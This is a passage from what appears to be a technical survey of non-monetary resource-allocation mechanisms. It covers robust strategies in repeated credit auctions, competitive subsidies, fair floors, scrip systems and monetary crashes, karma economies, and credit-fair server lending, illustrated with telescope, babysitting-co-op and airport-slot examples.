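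*Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* states the general bound. If agent j has share α_j and values a random fraction α_j of rounds at 1 and the rest at 0, the common fraction can be at most

1 − ∏(1 − α_j).

With n equal shares, this is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 0.75 for two agents and falls towards 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) as n grows.

These all-or-nothing values are also the hardest case for a single agent. *Online Resource Sharing* proves that, under any mechanism, a strategy that secures a fraction β of ideal utility for such an agent can be adapted to any other distribution. The agent calls a night "good" if its value is in the top fraction α, and plays as if all good nights were worth the same. It wins a fraction β of the good nights, and these are worth as much on average as the ones it loses, so it gets a fraction β of its ideal utility.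 To find robust strategies, we therefore only need to work out what fraction of its good nights an agent can win.

### Fixed and random bids

Gorokh and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind, a fraction of 1/2, for repeated first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid in credits. Their result also covers rounds with several items and many kinds of preferences over bundles, but not cases where items are useful only together.

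For a single telescope, the strategy is to bid 2 credits on every good night. With one credit issued per night over 600 nights, each of the ten groups starts with 60 credits, and its nine rivals have 540 between them. The rivals cannot tell which nights are good for the group, so to block it they have to bid more than 2 credits on nights it doesn't want as well. They have enough credits to do this on at most 270 nights. The other 330 include about 33 of the group's 60 good nights, and its own credits pay for 30 of those.

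When shares are small, no other fixed bid does better than 2. A group that bids more than 2 has the budget to win fewer than half of its good nights. If it bids some b below 2, its rivals can bid slightly more than b on a fraction 1/b of all nights, which is more than half.

A random bid is harder to block because the rivals do not know how much they need to bid. In *Online Resource Sharing*, the agent draws each bid evenly from the range between 0 and 1 + √2, or about 2.41. For a group with a small share, the guarantee depends on how the rivals bid:

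- If the rivals bid 1 every night, they use up their credits exactly. The group wins 1 − 1/2.41, or 58.6 percent, of its good nights, and pays 1.71 on average when it wins. This costs one credit per good night, which is exactly what it has.
- If the rivals bid an amount b above 1, they can afford only a fraction 1/b of the nights. On those nights they block the group with probability b/2.41. The product is 1/2.41 again, so they block no more than before.
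- If the rivals bid an amount b below 1, the group wins more often and may run out of credits. But it pays only (2.41 + b)/2 on average per win, so it can afford more than 58.6 percent of its good nights.

The full proof also covers rivals who change their bids over time and gives a guarantee of 2 − √2, or about 0.586. In simulations with all-or-nothing values and up to 30 agents, those who all used random bids got close to the ceiling of 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. When all of them bid a fixed 2, they got only half of their ideal utility.

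Drawing bids from a different distribution cannot improve much on this. To secure a fraction β, an agent with a small share must bid below x with probability at most (1 − β)x, for every x ≥ 1. Otherwise its rivals could hold it below β by bidding x until their credits ran out. The agent must therefore bid high fairly often, and *Online Resource Sharing* shows that if β exceeds 0.6, these high bids use up its credits too soon. This ceiling applies to strategies that draw every bid from the same distribution and ignore how many credits remain.

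Against an agent that may use any strategy, the same work gives the rivals a way of bidding that holds it to 1 − 1/e. They bid 0 on 37 percent of nights and draw a random bid of up to 2.39 on the others, for an average of one credit per night. They choose the distribution so that an agent that expects to spend c credits on a good night wins it with a probability of at most

0.368 + 0.264c.

Every credit buys the same extra chance of winning, so the agent gains nothing by timing its bids cleverly. It has one credit per good night, which gives it a 0.632 probability of winning.

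### Competitive subsidies

First-price bidding lets colluding rivals choose exactly how much to bid. Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, take this choice away. Each night, an agent either requests the telescope or does not, and the designer picks one of the requesters at random. If there are k requesters, the winner pays

(8/3) × k/(k + 1) credits.

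The winner pays 1.33 credits if it was the only requester, 1.78 if there were two and 2 if there were three. Lin and colleagues call this discount for uncontested nights a competitive subsidy. An agent that requests the telescope on its good nights for as long as it has credits secures 5/8 of its ideal utility.

The main steps of the proof are easiest to follow for a group with a small share. Such a group has one credit per good night, and its rivals together have about one credit per night.

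1. **The group's credits last.** If k rivals request on some night, they would block the group with probability k/(k + 1). The winning rival pays 8/3 times this probability. The rivals therefore spend 8/3 credits for every request they block per good night, so with one credit per night they can block at most 3/8 of the group's requests. The group wins at least 5/8.
2. **The group runs out of credits.** Suppose one rival requests on a fraction x of nights, and none on the rest. The group wins a fraction 1 − x/2 of its requests and spends (8/3)(1/2 − x/6) credits per good night. The rivals spend (8/3)(x/2) per night. For the group to run out no later than its rivals, x can be at most 3/4. The group then spends exactly one credit per good night and wins 5/8 of its requests. If x is smaller, each win costs less and the group wins more before it runs out.
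3. **Several rivals request at once.** This makes each of the group's wins more expensive, but it costs the rivals even more. If they always request in pairs, the group has won at least 0.656 of its good nights by the time it runs out. Lin and colleagues show that mixing different numbers of requesters doesn't help the rivals either.

The factor 8/3 balances the two dangers. A higher price would make blocking more expensive, but the group would run out of credits sooner. The price must also depend on the number of requesters. *Robust Equilibria* shows that charging a fixed amount for every request cannot secure much more than 1/2 for everyone when shares are small. Lin and colleagues searched numerically for a better payment rule of the same kind and found none that secures more than 0.625. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that no such rule does better.

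The improvement from 0.586 to 0.625 matters mainly over long horizons, because all these guarantees hold only up to an error that shrinks like √(log T/T) over T nights. Ignoring constants, this error is about 0.10 for 600 nights and 0.03 for 10,000, compared with an improvement of 0.04. Groups that need several nights in a row are a separate problem. Lin and colleagues report that Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023) secured a fraction of 1/2 for them with a first-price auction and a minimum bid, and showed that this is the best possible fraction in that setting.

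When agents have equal shares and the same distribution of values, a robust strategy also limits the price of anarchy. The sum of their ideal utilities is at least the first best, so a guarantee of λ means the price of anarchy is at most 1/λ. For any number of agents, this bound is 2 for fixed bids, 1.71 for random bids and 1.6 for competitive subsidies.

### Why a robust strategy may not be an equilibrium

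A strategy that protects an agent against hostile rivals may not be its best response to rivals who use the same strategy. This happens under dynamic max-min fairness, which uses no credits and gives each night to the requester that has won the fewest nights so far relative to its fair share.

An agent that requests its good nights can again secure about 1/2. Suppose it ends the season having won a fraction w of its fair share. A rival can beat it only while that rival has won no more than a fraction w of its own share. The rivals can therefore win at most w(1 − α)T nights while they have priority over the agent, and only a fraction α of these are good nights for it. It loses at most a fraction w(1 − α) of its requests, so

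w ≥ 1 − w(1 − α), which gives w ≥ 1/(2 − α).

In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (2023), Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos find that agents under the rule come close to their optimal utility, given mild assumptions about the distribution of values.

Two groups that each request the half of the nights they value most are not in equilibrium. Suppose their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the first group is behind, its request always succeeds. If its rival wanted the same night, the first group gains a win and the rival misses one, so the difference between their totals changes by two. When the first group is ahead, its request succeeds only if the rival doesn't want the night, and the difference changes by one. A successful request therefore uses up more priority on average when a group is behind, so it should be choosier then.

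The first group does best by requesting nights worth more than about 0.55 when it is behind and more than about 0.37 when it is ahead. This raises its utility by about 0.8 percent compared with always using a threshold of 0.5, so the best response to a fixed threshold is not itself a fixed threshold. *Robust Equilibria* reports a proof by Onyeze and colleagues that dynamic max-min fairness can have no equilibrium in fixed thresholds, even with two agents.

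### Mechanisms that provide both

*Robust Equilibria* presents a mechanism in which the same simple strategy is both robust and an approximate equilibrium. Each agent gets a budget of requests equal to its fair share of the rounds, plus a small reserve. Every request counts against the budget, whether it wins or not. The designer announces in advance each requester's chance of winning against every possible set of other requesters.

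An agent's requests cannot affect how many requests its rivals have left. If the rivals request only their good nights, every request the agent makes has the same chance of success, so it should save its requests for its own good nights.

With two groups whose shares are 1/4 and 3/4, the designer gives the smaller group a 3/4 chance of winning when both request the same night. The smaller group needs this advantage because most of its requests collide with the larger group's. Each group then wins 81 percent of its requests, the highest rate possible with these shares. A hostile rival cannot reduce this rate, because the worst it can do is use all its requests, which it also does in equilibrium.

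With more than two groups, the equilibrium still reaches the ceiling, but the guarantee falls to about 1/2. Suppose ten groups have equal shares and the designer picks at random among each night's requesters. In equilibrium, each group wins 65 percent of its requests. But if nine groups take turns so that exactly one of them requests on nine nights out of ten, the remaining group wins only 55 percent of its requests.

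The designer must also choose the odds carefully. *Robust Equilibria* gives an example in which one agent usually loses to a single rival but always wins against two or more. This agent's equilibrium utility is the same as with random selection. But with ten groups, rivals who take turns can limit the agent to 19 percent of its ideal utility.

Competitive subsidies get closer to the ceiling in both respects. At the original prices, if every group requests only its good nights, the groups finish with unspent credits, so they would gain by requesting more often. For many groups with equal shares, Lin and colleagues raise prices by about 2 percent so that each group expects to spend its whole budget.

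An agent might still gain by requesting less. When fewer agents compete, the remaining requesters spend more on average, so an agent with few good nights could hold back its requests until its rivals run out of budget. Lin and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of requests and make requests on behalf of any agent that falls too far below it. With these changes, requesting one's good nights is an approximate equilibrium. An agent who does so gets at least 1 − 1/e of its ideal utility if everyone else does the same, and about 0.61 of it if they do not. When shares are unequal, the designer treats each agent as several small agents with equal shares.

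### Bids that depend on the remaining budget

The earlier robust bidding strategies for the first-price auction ignored the current division of credits. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, lets an agent's bid depend on its share of all remaining credits and on the number of rounds left. The agent can then secure what Csóka calls the fair floor, minus an error whose per-round average goes to zero as T grows.

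Say that a value has rank 0.9 if it is higher than 90 percent of the agent's values, and let Q(u) be the value at rank u. For an agent with share α and value distribution D, the fair floor per round is

φ(α, D) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) u^(1/α − 1) du.

If α is 1/n, the second factor is u^(n−1), the probability that n − 1 independent draws all rank below u. The fair floor is therefore what an agent would get under the first best if all n agents had the same distribution of values as it does. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor equals α/(1 + α), which is 1/3 for one of two groups and 1/11 for one of ten.

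Agents whose needs vary more have a higher floor, because they gain more from choosing their nights. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* gives an example with three agents whose values all average 8. The fair floor is 2.67 for an agent whose value is always 8, 3.17 for one whose values range from 5 to 11, and 3.67 for one whose values range from 2 to 14.

When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Csóka's formula gives a simple bid:

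bid = value × (1 + α) × (all remaining credits ÷ remaining rounds).

Let α be the agent's current share of the credits. Suppose two telescope groups start with 300 credits each for 600 nights, so α = 1/2 for each group. The first group should bid 1.5 times its value on the first night. The group's future prospects are 600 × α/(1 + α), which fall by 2/9 for each credit it pays and rise by 2/9 for each credit its rival pays.

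If the group wins with value v, it gets v tonight but pays 1.5v credits, which lowers its prospects by v/3. Its net gain is 2v/3. Now suppose the rival bids 1.5t, for some t between 0 and 1. The rival wins whenever v is below t, and its payment raises the first group's prospects by t/3. On average, the first group gains

(2/3) × (1 − t²)/2 + t × t/3 = 1/3.

The result does not depend on t, so the rival cannot hurt the group by bidding higher or lower. If the rival bids more than 1.5, it always wins but pays so many credits that the group gains more than 1/3. The same calculation works at every later division of credits, and its approximation errors add up to at most a multiple of log T over the season.

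Several colluding rivals can do no more harm to a group than one rival with all their credits, because whenever they outbid the group, their combined credits fall by the highest bid among them. When the group wins, it pays its own bid, so its rivals cannot drain its credits by pushing up the price, as a rival could in the second-price auction. With three groups and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can therefore secure a utility of about 0.25 per night. In the all-pay auction, the third group got less than this when its rivals took turns.

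*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* had already given a mechanism with the same floor, but it requires agents to report their distributions and the designer to keep an account between every pair of agents. In the first-price auction, an agent needs to know only its own distribution and can keep it private.

The proven error terms are large for short horizons. For two telescope groups with values between 0 and 1, Csóka's explicit bound allows an error of about 500 over 600 nights. The floor for that season is only 200, so the bound guarantees nothing. Over 60,000 nights, it guarantees 96 percent of the floor. The constants are probably conservative, but a committee planning a single season cannot rely on the theorem alone.

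### What this means for the 0.6 ceiling

We can compare the fair floor with ideal utility in the hardest case. Suppose an agent has share a, values a random fraction a of rounds at v, and values the rest at 0. Then Q(u) is v for ranks above 1 − a and 0 below, so its floor is

∫ v u^(1/a − 1) du, from 1 − a to 1, = a·v·[1 − (1 − a)^(1/a)].

The participant's ideal utility is a·v, so the floor is a fraction 1 − (1 − a)^(1/a) of it. This fraction is always at least 1 − 1/e, because 1 − a ≤ e^(−a) and therefore (1 − a)^(1/a) ≤ 1/e.

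| Fair share | Floor as a fraction of ideal utility, all-or-nothing values | Same, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| 1/3 | 0.704 | 0.900 |
| 1/10 | 0.651 | 0.957 |
| 1/100 | 0.634 | 0.995 |

The ceiling of 0.6 therefore applies to strategies that ignore the remaining budget, not to the first-price auction itself. An agent that adjusts its bids to its remaining credits can secure at least 0.632 over a long enough horizon, more than the 0.625 from competitive subsidies. For n agents with equal shares, the fraction for all-or-nothing values is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, the most that any mechanism can guarantee everyone.

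The simpler strategies still have a practical advantage. A research group only has to recognise its best nights to use competitive subsidies. To secure the fair floor, it must know its full distribution of values and use a new bidding formula each night, which is easier to do with software than by hand.

### What the floor implies for equilibria

The usual price of anarchy compares total utilities, which requires a common unit. Csóka instead uses the Pareto price of anarchy, which needs no common unit. It is at most λ for an outcome if no feasible allocation would give every agent more than λ times its utility in that outcome.

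Csóka proves that this number is at most 1.283 in every Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the first-price credit auction, for any number of agents, as T grows. No allocation could therefore make everyone more than 28.3 percent better off. The result follows from two facts:

- In equilibrium, every agent gets at least its fair floor per round, up to a vanishing error.
- No allocation gives every agent more than 1.283 times its fair floor, as *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* proves.

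A weaker version of the second fact has a short proof. Under any allocation, at least one agent wins no more than its fair share of rounds, so it gets at most its ideal utility, which is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times its floor. The better constant requires a longer analysis of how agents' good rounds overlap. If the comparison covers only allocations that give each agent no more than its fair share of rounds, the factor falls to 1.147.

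The bound is much stronger when agents have equal shares and the same distribution of values. The minimum payoffs each agent can secure then add up to the first best, so total welfare in every equilibrium approaches the first best as T grows. The earlier result that the price of anarchy vanishes in a credit mechanism covered only two agents but did not require them to be alike.

When agents differ, the bound of 1.283 limits only improvements that benefit everyone. It does not rule out an allocation that doubles one group's utility while slightly reducing another's. Csóka leaves open whether analyzing equilibria directly could give better bounds on total welfare.

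*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* shows that if each agent's guaranteed floor depends only on that agent's own share and distribution, a designer can't raise it for some agents without lowering it for others. With n identical agents, for example, the floors already add up to the full first best.

### When rivals can predict an agent's needs

All the strategies for credit auctions rely on rivals not knowing which nights are good for the agent, so that they waste credits blocking nights it doesn't want. Csóka's proof also requires each agent's values to be independent over time, because past values would otherwise help rivals predict its current one. By contrast, *Online Resource Sharing* reports that the guarantees of dynamic max-min fairness extend to values that are correlated over time.

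Shared preferences are harder to deal with. If all ten research groups value only the same 60 moonless nights, each can get six of them on average, or 10 percent of its ideal utility. No bidding strategy can secure more for every group, because the other 540 nights have no value to any of them.

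## Currencies that are earned as well as spent

In the credit auctions described so far, agents start with an endowment that they can only spend, and the designer has to issue new credits when the season ends. If payments go to other agents instead, the same credits can circulate indefinitely. An agent that has run out can earn more by helping the others or giving way to them.

### Two people who trade favours

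Suppose two astronomers sometimes cover each other's shifts. On a quarter of nights the first needs cover and the second is free, on another quarter the roles are reversed, and on the remaining half no favour is possible. A favour lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4. Only the helper knows whether he is free, so when he declines, his colleague cannot tell whether he is busy or unwilling.

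Guo and Hörner suggest that Möbius (2001) may have been the first to show that a running count of favours can sustain cooperation in this situation. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, call the rule a "chips mechanism". Each person starts with N chips, and whoever can help does so as long as the other has a chip to give in return. The rule needs no designer to enforce it, because helping someone without chips earns nothing.

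The first astronomer can hold any number of chips from 0 to 2N. The two astronomers are equally likely to need a favour, so in the long run all 2N + 1 numbers are equally likely. A favour fails only when the astronomer who needs it has no chips. The pair therefore misses a fraction 1/(2N + 1) of all favours, which is a third with one chip each and a ninth with four chips each.

The astronomers cannot simply start with a hundred chips each, because the more chips a person has, the longer it will be before another one is useful. If the discount factor is 0.9 per night and they start with two chips each, an astronomer who already has three would value a fourth at only 0.73, less than he loses by doing the favour. He would claim to be busy, and the rule would break down. At this level of patience the pair can sustain only one chip each, but with a discount factor of 0.99 they can sustain four.

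The chip rule also gives every favour the same weight, whatever the current balance. Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), in *Trading Favors*, let the exchange rate between favours vary with how far ahead each player is, and let claims grow or shrink over time. In the best equilibria, the relative price of favours falls as a player's entitlement rises, and the player who is behind gradually recovers during periods without favours. Guo and Hörner report that, in Hauser and Hopenhayn's numerical work, weighting all favours equally can reduce the surplus by up to 30 percent.

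Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell use a similar model to explain the purpose of this gradual forgiveness. The person who is ahead has the least reason to do another favour and can always pretend that no opportunity came up. If the other person's debt shrinks after every quiet round, anyone who pretends loses part of what they are owed. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell show that this kind of arrangement yields more in total than a simple one in which each person waits for repayment before helping again. They also find that when quiet rounds are rare, the two may do better by keeping no running count and both withdrawing cooperation after a quiet round. They then almost never have to carry out this threat, and they get close to the first best.

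### Why strangers need tokens

The two astronomers could keep their count in their heads, so they do not need the chips. Monetary theorists also ask whether ordinary money is necessary. Wallace, in *The mechanism design approach to monetary theory*, calls money "essential" if people could not reach some desirable allocation without it. He argues that money is never essential when everyone knows everything that everyone has done. Past actions then determine how much money each person holds, and holdings determine what people do next, so people could base their actions directly on past actions instead.

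Money can help only when this knowledge is incomplete. Wallace traces the idea to Ostroy, who described money as a substitute for knowledge of previous actions, and to later work by Townsend and Kocherlakota. Kocherlakota stated the conclusion in the title of a 1998 article, *Money Is Memory*. Someone who has helped a stranger can show the next stranger a coin as evidence. He can hide some of his coins but can't show more than he has, unless he counterfeits them.

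By this standard, a telescope committee with complete records does not need credits. It could look up each group's past bids and awards and calculate who should get the telescope tonight. A credit balance still gives the committee a short summary that users can understand. Credits do more than summarise in a large network without a central record. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) gives the example of eMule, a file-sharing program in which users keep a separate history with each other user and favour those who have sent them files. Two users picked at random have probably never interacted, so most of these histories are empty. With scrip, a user can earn a credit from one stranger and spend it with another.

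### How many credits a scrip system needs

In Kash and colleagues' model, one agent requests a service each round and must have a credit to pay for it. Agents who can provide it decide whether to volunteer, and the system picks one volunteer at random. The requester pays one credit and gains utility v, while the provider loses utility c, which is smaller than v.

Agents in this model do well with a threshold strategy, which means volunteering only when they have fewer than k credits. An agent that already has k − 1 credits should earn one more if

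c ≤ v × E[d(J)],

where J is the time until an agent that starts with k credits and stops working at k runs out, and d(J) is the discount over that time. The extra credit makes a difference only at the moment when the agent would otherwise have had nothing to pay with. The astronomer who refused to earn a fourth chip followed the same reasoning. Kash and colleagues prove that if the population is large and patient enough, there is an approximate equilibrium in which everyone uses a threshold.

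Kash and colleagues also work out how credits spread among agents. When all agents are alike, the share with i credits is proportional to λ^i for every i up to the threshold, where the average number of credits per agent determines λ. The table applies this result to a babysitting cooperative. It assumes that the burden of babysitting for an evening is half as large as the benefit of an evening out, and that a couple discounts future benefits by about 10 percent over the average time between evenings out. Where there are several equilibria, the table uses the one with the highest threshold, as Kash and colleagues do.

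| Average credits per couple | Threshold | Couples with no credits | Requests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 66% | 34% |
| 1 | 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 3 | 12% | 88% |
| 2.2 | none | – | 0% |

In a babysitting co-op where couples earn credits by babysitting and spend them on evenings out, having few credits in circulation leaves most couples with none to spend. Adding credits helps until the average reaches about 2.12 per couple, and then the system collapses. At an average of 2.2, a third credit is worth only 0.48 of an evening out, less than the 0.5 a couple gives up by babysitting to earn it, so couples would stop babysitting once they had two. But the average cannot be 2.2 if no couple holds more than two credits, so every couple reaches the limit and nobody babysits.

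Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, prove that such a critical average always exists and call the collapse a "monetary crash". They compare it with the history of the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a group of parents in Washington who paid each other in coupons, each worth half an hour of babysitting. When couples wanted to save coupons, they went out less and looked for more babysitting. One couple could earn coupons only when another went out, so nobody managed to save. The co-op tried requiring members to go out at a certain frequency, which did not work. It then issued more coupons, and activity recovered. Eventually there were so many coupons that most couples felt rich, and those who wanted to go out could not find a babysitter.

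*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2007), an earlier version, advises designers to keep adding money until the system is about to crash. The 2012 version adds that a cautious designer should stop somewhat earlier, since a small error about the agents could cause a crash. In the table, an average of 2 leaves a margin of only 6 percent. The designer can change the price of a service instead of the number of credits. Doubling the price has the same effect as halving everyone's balance.

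The crash depends on fixed prices. Kash and colleagues expect that if members could negotiate prices, an excess of credits would raise prices instead of stopping trade. They warn that negotiable prices bring speculation, booms and busts, and they favour a compromise in which the designer occasionally adjusts a fixed price.

According to Kash and colleagues, Johnson and co-authors (2014) showed that a designer can also improve welfare by favoring volunteers with few credits. This gives work to the agents most likely to have a request refused. Kash and colleagues warn, however, that if a couple with no coupons can count on the next job, couples have less reason to save, and the system may crash at a lower supply of coupons.

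### Hoarders, newcomers and false identities

Some people collect credits for their own sake. Kash and colleagues mention contributors to SETI@home, a volunteer computing project, who returned fake results to climb its rankings. Suppose a co-op of 100 couples has 200 coupons, and ten couples hoard 110 of them, leaving the other 90 couples with an average of one each. The share of those 90 couples' requests that are met falls from 88 to roughly 54 percent. The designer can issue more coupons to compensate. Hoarders even make a crash less likely, because they will always work for another coupon, but the extra coupons would become a problem if the hoarders started spending.

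Altruists, who help others without taking credits, have the same effect as extra credits. A few of them make everyone better off, but too many can stop all the others from working. In an example from Kash and colleagues, each member can meet 1 percent of requests and makes one request a day. A member gains 1 when their request is met and loses 0.1 when they meet someone else's, with a discount factor of 0.9999 per day. About 1,150 altruists would then leave only one request in 100,000 unmet. A member's future requests are worth 10,000 in total, so the unmet ones are worth 0.1, no more than the member would lose by meeting a single request. Everyone else therefore stops volunteering, however large the network is.

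Any system that treats newcomers better than members with bad records gives those members a reason to leave and rejoin. Kazaa, a file-sharing network, rated users by how much they uploaded relative to what they downloaded, and gave new users an average rating. Users found they could download freely until their rating fell, then delete their stored information and return as newcomers. Kash and colleagues recommend that new members of a scrip system start with no credits, so that nobody gains by rejoining. As membership grows, the designer can lower the price of a service to keep purchasing power per member constant.

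Even when new accounts start with no credits, users have a reason to create false identities ("sybils"). If the system picks volunteers at random, a user with three accounts is more likely to get the job. The first few extra accounts bring most of the benefit, so making accounts even moderately hard to open would keep the number small. Other users may also gain, because a user who earns credits easily has less need to save them and works less often. But this reduced saving has the same effect as adding credits and can cause a crash.

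Members who collude by pooling their credits usually help everyone, because a member who has run out can still pay from the pool. Kash and colleagues conclude that the system could provide this benefit directly by lending credits. Lending, however, brings back the problem of identity, because a user can escape a debt by leaving, whereas a user with a positive balance would lose it. Wallace makes a similar point about ordinary money, that any kind of credit requires some knowledge of what people have done.

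### Karma: earning credits by giving way

A scrip system with a fixed price treats all requests alike, so a couple cannot show that tonight matters more than last week. Karma mechanisms let agents bid, and agents earn karma by letting someone else have the good rather than by doing work. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of priority lanes on a motorway. Each day, drivers bid karma for access, the highest bidders get in and pay, and the operator shares the payments among all users.

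Suppose three research groups share a telescope and start with 12 credits each. Every night the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which the designer divides equally among all three groups.

| Night | Bids (A, B, C) | Winner and payment | Each group receives | New balances (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3, 1 | A pays 3 | 1 | 10, 13, 13 |
| 2 | 2, 9, 6 | B pays 6 | 2 | 12, 9, 15 |
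| 3 | 3, 1, 8 | C pays 3 | 1 | 13, 10, 13 |

The credits always total 36. Each group has won once, but B has the fewest credits because it won on the night when another group also bid high. B can recover by letting other groups win for a few nights. If there is no last night, unspent credits also keep their value.

Redistribution gives a losing bidder a reason to push up the price, at the risk of winning a night it does not want. On the second night, C's losing bid of 6 set the price, and C got a third of it back. If C had bid 8, it would still have lost but would have received 2.67 credits instead of 2. With hundreds of bidders, though, one agent's bid rarely sets the price.

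The value of a unit of karma to one agent depends on how the others use theirs. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* studies a large population in which agents meet in random pairs and compete for the good. Each agent bids according to its current urgency and karma balance. In a stationary Nash equilibrium, this bidding rule is each agent's best response to the distribution of karma and urgency across the population, and the bidding keeps that distribution constant. The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists. In its numerical results for identical agents, the allocation is efficient and fair over time if the agents care enough about the future.

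Karma, like fixed endowments, cannot reveal absolute need. Elokda and colleagues therefore judge it by long-run Nash welfare, the product of users' average utilities, because rescaling one user's values does not change which allocation scores best. They show that karma equilibria maximise this measure under certain conditions.

The designer must also decide how many currencies to use. If a city used one karma currency for both roads and electricity, a household that works from home could save on road access and bid more for power. Two currencies would prevent that trade, but they would also stop any household from spending its whole share of road access on electricity. Elokda and colleagues regard this choice as a way to set the scope within which an allocation should be fair.

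### Learning what karma is worth

Berriaud and colleagues' pacing rule for fixed endowments sets a spending target for each round. They had to change it for karma because the total amount of karma is constant, so agents cannot all meet a common target that would use up their balances. Under the new rule, an agent that has just paid more than it received raises its multiplier, which lowers its later bids, while one that received more than it paid lowers its multiplier and bids higher.

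This comparison does not determine the overall level of bids. If every agent halved its bids, the same agents would win, and both payments and receipts would halve. Berriaud and colleagues therefore modify the rule further so that it leads to a single set of multipliers. They prove that when all agents follow the rule, their average behaviour converges to a unique stable point. As with fixed endowments, the rule does well against a fixed distribution of rival bids, and it is an approximate equilibrium when many auctions run in parallel.

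### Lending computing capacity and getting it back

In the karma auctions, everyone competes for a resource that belongs to no one in particular. Departments that pool their servers, by contrast, each contribute capacity and expect to get back what they lend. Zahedi and Freeman (2026) study such pools in *Credit Fairness*. Each agent contributes a fixed amount every round and values each unit equally up to its current demand, so agents report quantities instead of bidding.

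Suppose three departments contribute one server each. The first two need two servers in each of three rounds. The third needs none in the first two rounds and six in the last. A common rule, static max-min fairness, divides the servers as equally as demands allow in each round, regardless of earlier allocations. The first two departments then get 1.5 servers each in the first two rounds, and all three get one each in the last. Across the three rounds, the first two departments get a total of four each and the third gets one, although each wanted six.

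Vuppalapati and colleagues (2023) designed a system named Karma to address this problem. In every round, Karma guarantees each agent a chosen fraction of its own contribution and gives priority for the rest to the agents that have received least so far. Agents earn credits when others borrow from them and spend credits when they borrow. Zahedi and Freeman show that Karma can still leave an agent worse off than if it had kept its servers to itself, unless the guaranteed fraction is 100 percent.

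They propose a stricter standard, credit fairness, which requires a system of credits with five properties:

1. An agent that uses less than it contributes cannot lose credits, and one that uses more cannot gain them. The change is never larger than the difference.
2. An agent gains at least one credit for every unit of its capacity that the others make use of.
3. The total number of credits never grows.
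4. An agent that is not in debt can always use as much as it contributes. An agent in debt can count on that amount minus its debt.
5. No agent gets more than its contribution plus its credits while another agent with unmet demand gets less than its own contribution plus credits.

LendRecoup, a mechanism that Zahedi and Freeman designed to meet this standard, allocates servers in the first two rounds of the example as static max-min fairness does. After those rounds, the third department has 2 credits and the others have −1 each, so in the last round it can claim its own server plus two more, while the others can claim none. Each department ends up with three servers in total.

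A system that rewards lending gives agents a reason to lend strategically. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous mechanism (one that ignores who the agents are) can be credit fair, Pareto efficient and strategyproof, meaning that no agent ever gains from a false report. Their proof uses three agents that contribute one unit each:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand of agent 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
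| Demand of agent 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Demand of agent 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 gets if honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 gets if it reports 0 in round 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Agent 1 gives up one unit in the first round but gains half a unit in the second and a whole unit in the fifth, so its total rises from 4 to 4.5. In the second round, its claim is as strong as agent 3's because both have lent a unit. The lie also pushes agent 2 further into debt, so agent 2 still owes a unit in the fifth round and gets nothing. If agent 1 had been honest, agent 2 would have cleared its debt by then and could have claimed one unit.

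Any two of the three properties are compatible. Static max-min fairness is strategyproof and efficient, LendRecoup is efficient and credit fair, and a rule that leaves each agent with its own servers is strategyproof and credit fair. Zahedi and Freeman leave open whether a mechanism that treats agents differently could have all three. Under LendRecoup, an agent cannot gain from a lie in the same round. To gain later, agent 1 had to know that it would need three units in round 5 and that agent 2 would be competing for them.

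Zahedi and Freeman also simulated pools of 50 agents over 500 rounds, using 2011 demand records from a Google computing cluster. Under Karma with a guaranteed fraction of one half, about 36 percent of agents did worse than they would have alone, and the worst-off agent lost about 4 percent on average. No agent did worse under LendRecoup. Total server use was the same under both systems. Karma scored higher on one measure of equality, the utility of the worst-off agent relative to the median after adjusting for contributions (0.41 against 0.26). The simulation took demands directly from the records, so it does not show how either system would perform if agents lent strategically.

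LendRecoup lets balances go negative, which suits departments of one company but not a network whose members can escape a debt by leaving and returning under a new name.

### Credits for airport slots

Airlines plan their arrivals months ahead, but bad weather can reduce the number of planes an airport can land. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy*, propose that airlines trade the remaining slots for credits that they keep from one hour to the next. When capacity falls, each airline's entitlement shrinks in proportion. Its payment for the hour is

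(slots it uses − reduced entitlement) × price.

Suppose an airport's capacity falls from 52 arrivals an hour to 39, and an airline had planned three arrivals in that hour. The airline is now entitled to 2.25 slots. If the price of a slot is 40 credits, it can land all three planes and pay 30 credits, or land two and receive 10. The credits also settle fractions of a slot, which an airport can't physically allocate.

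An airline here can buy in one hour and sell in the next, as in the bargaining problem of Myerson and Satterthwaite. Kim and colleagues use the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that no mechanism can in general simultaneously guarantee efficient trade, truthful reports, no loss from taking part, and protection for airlines that do not trade. If credits have a steady value in future hours, agents treat them like money, so the limits on trade with money apply to them too.

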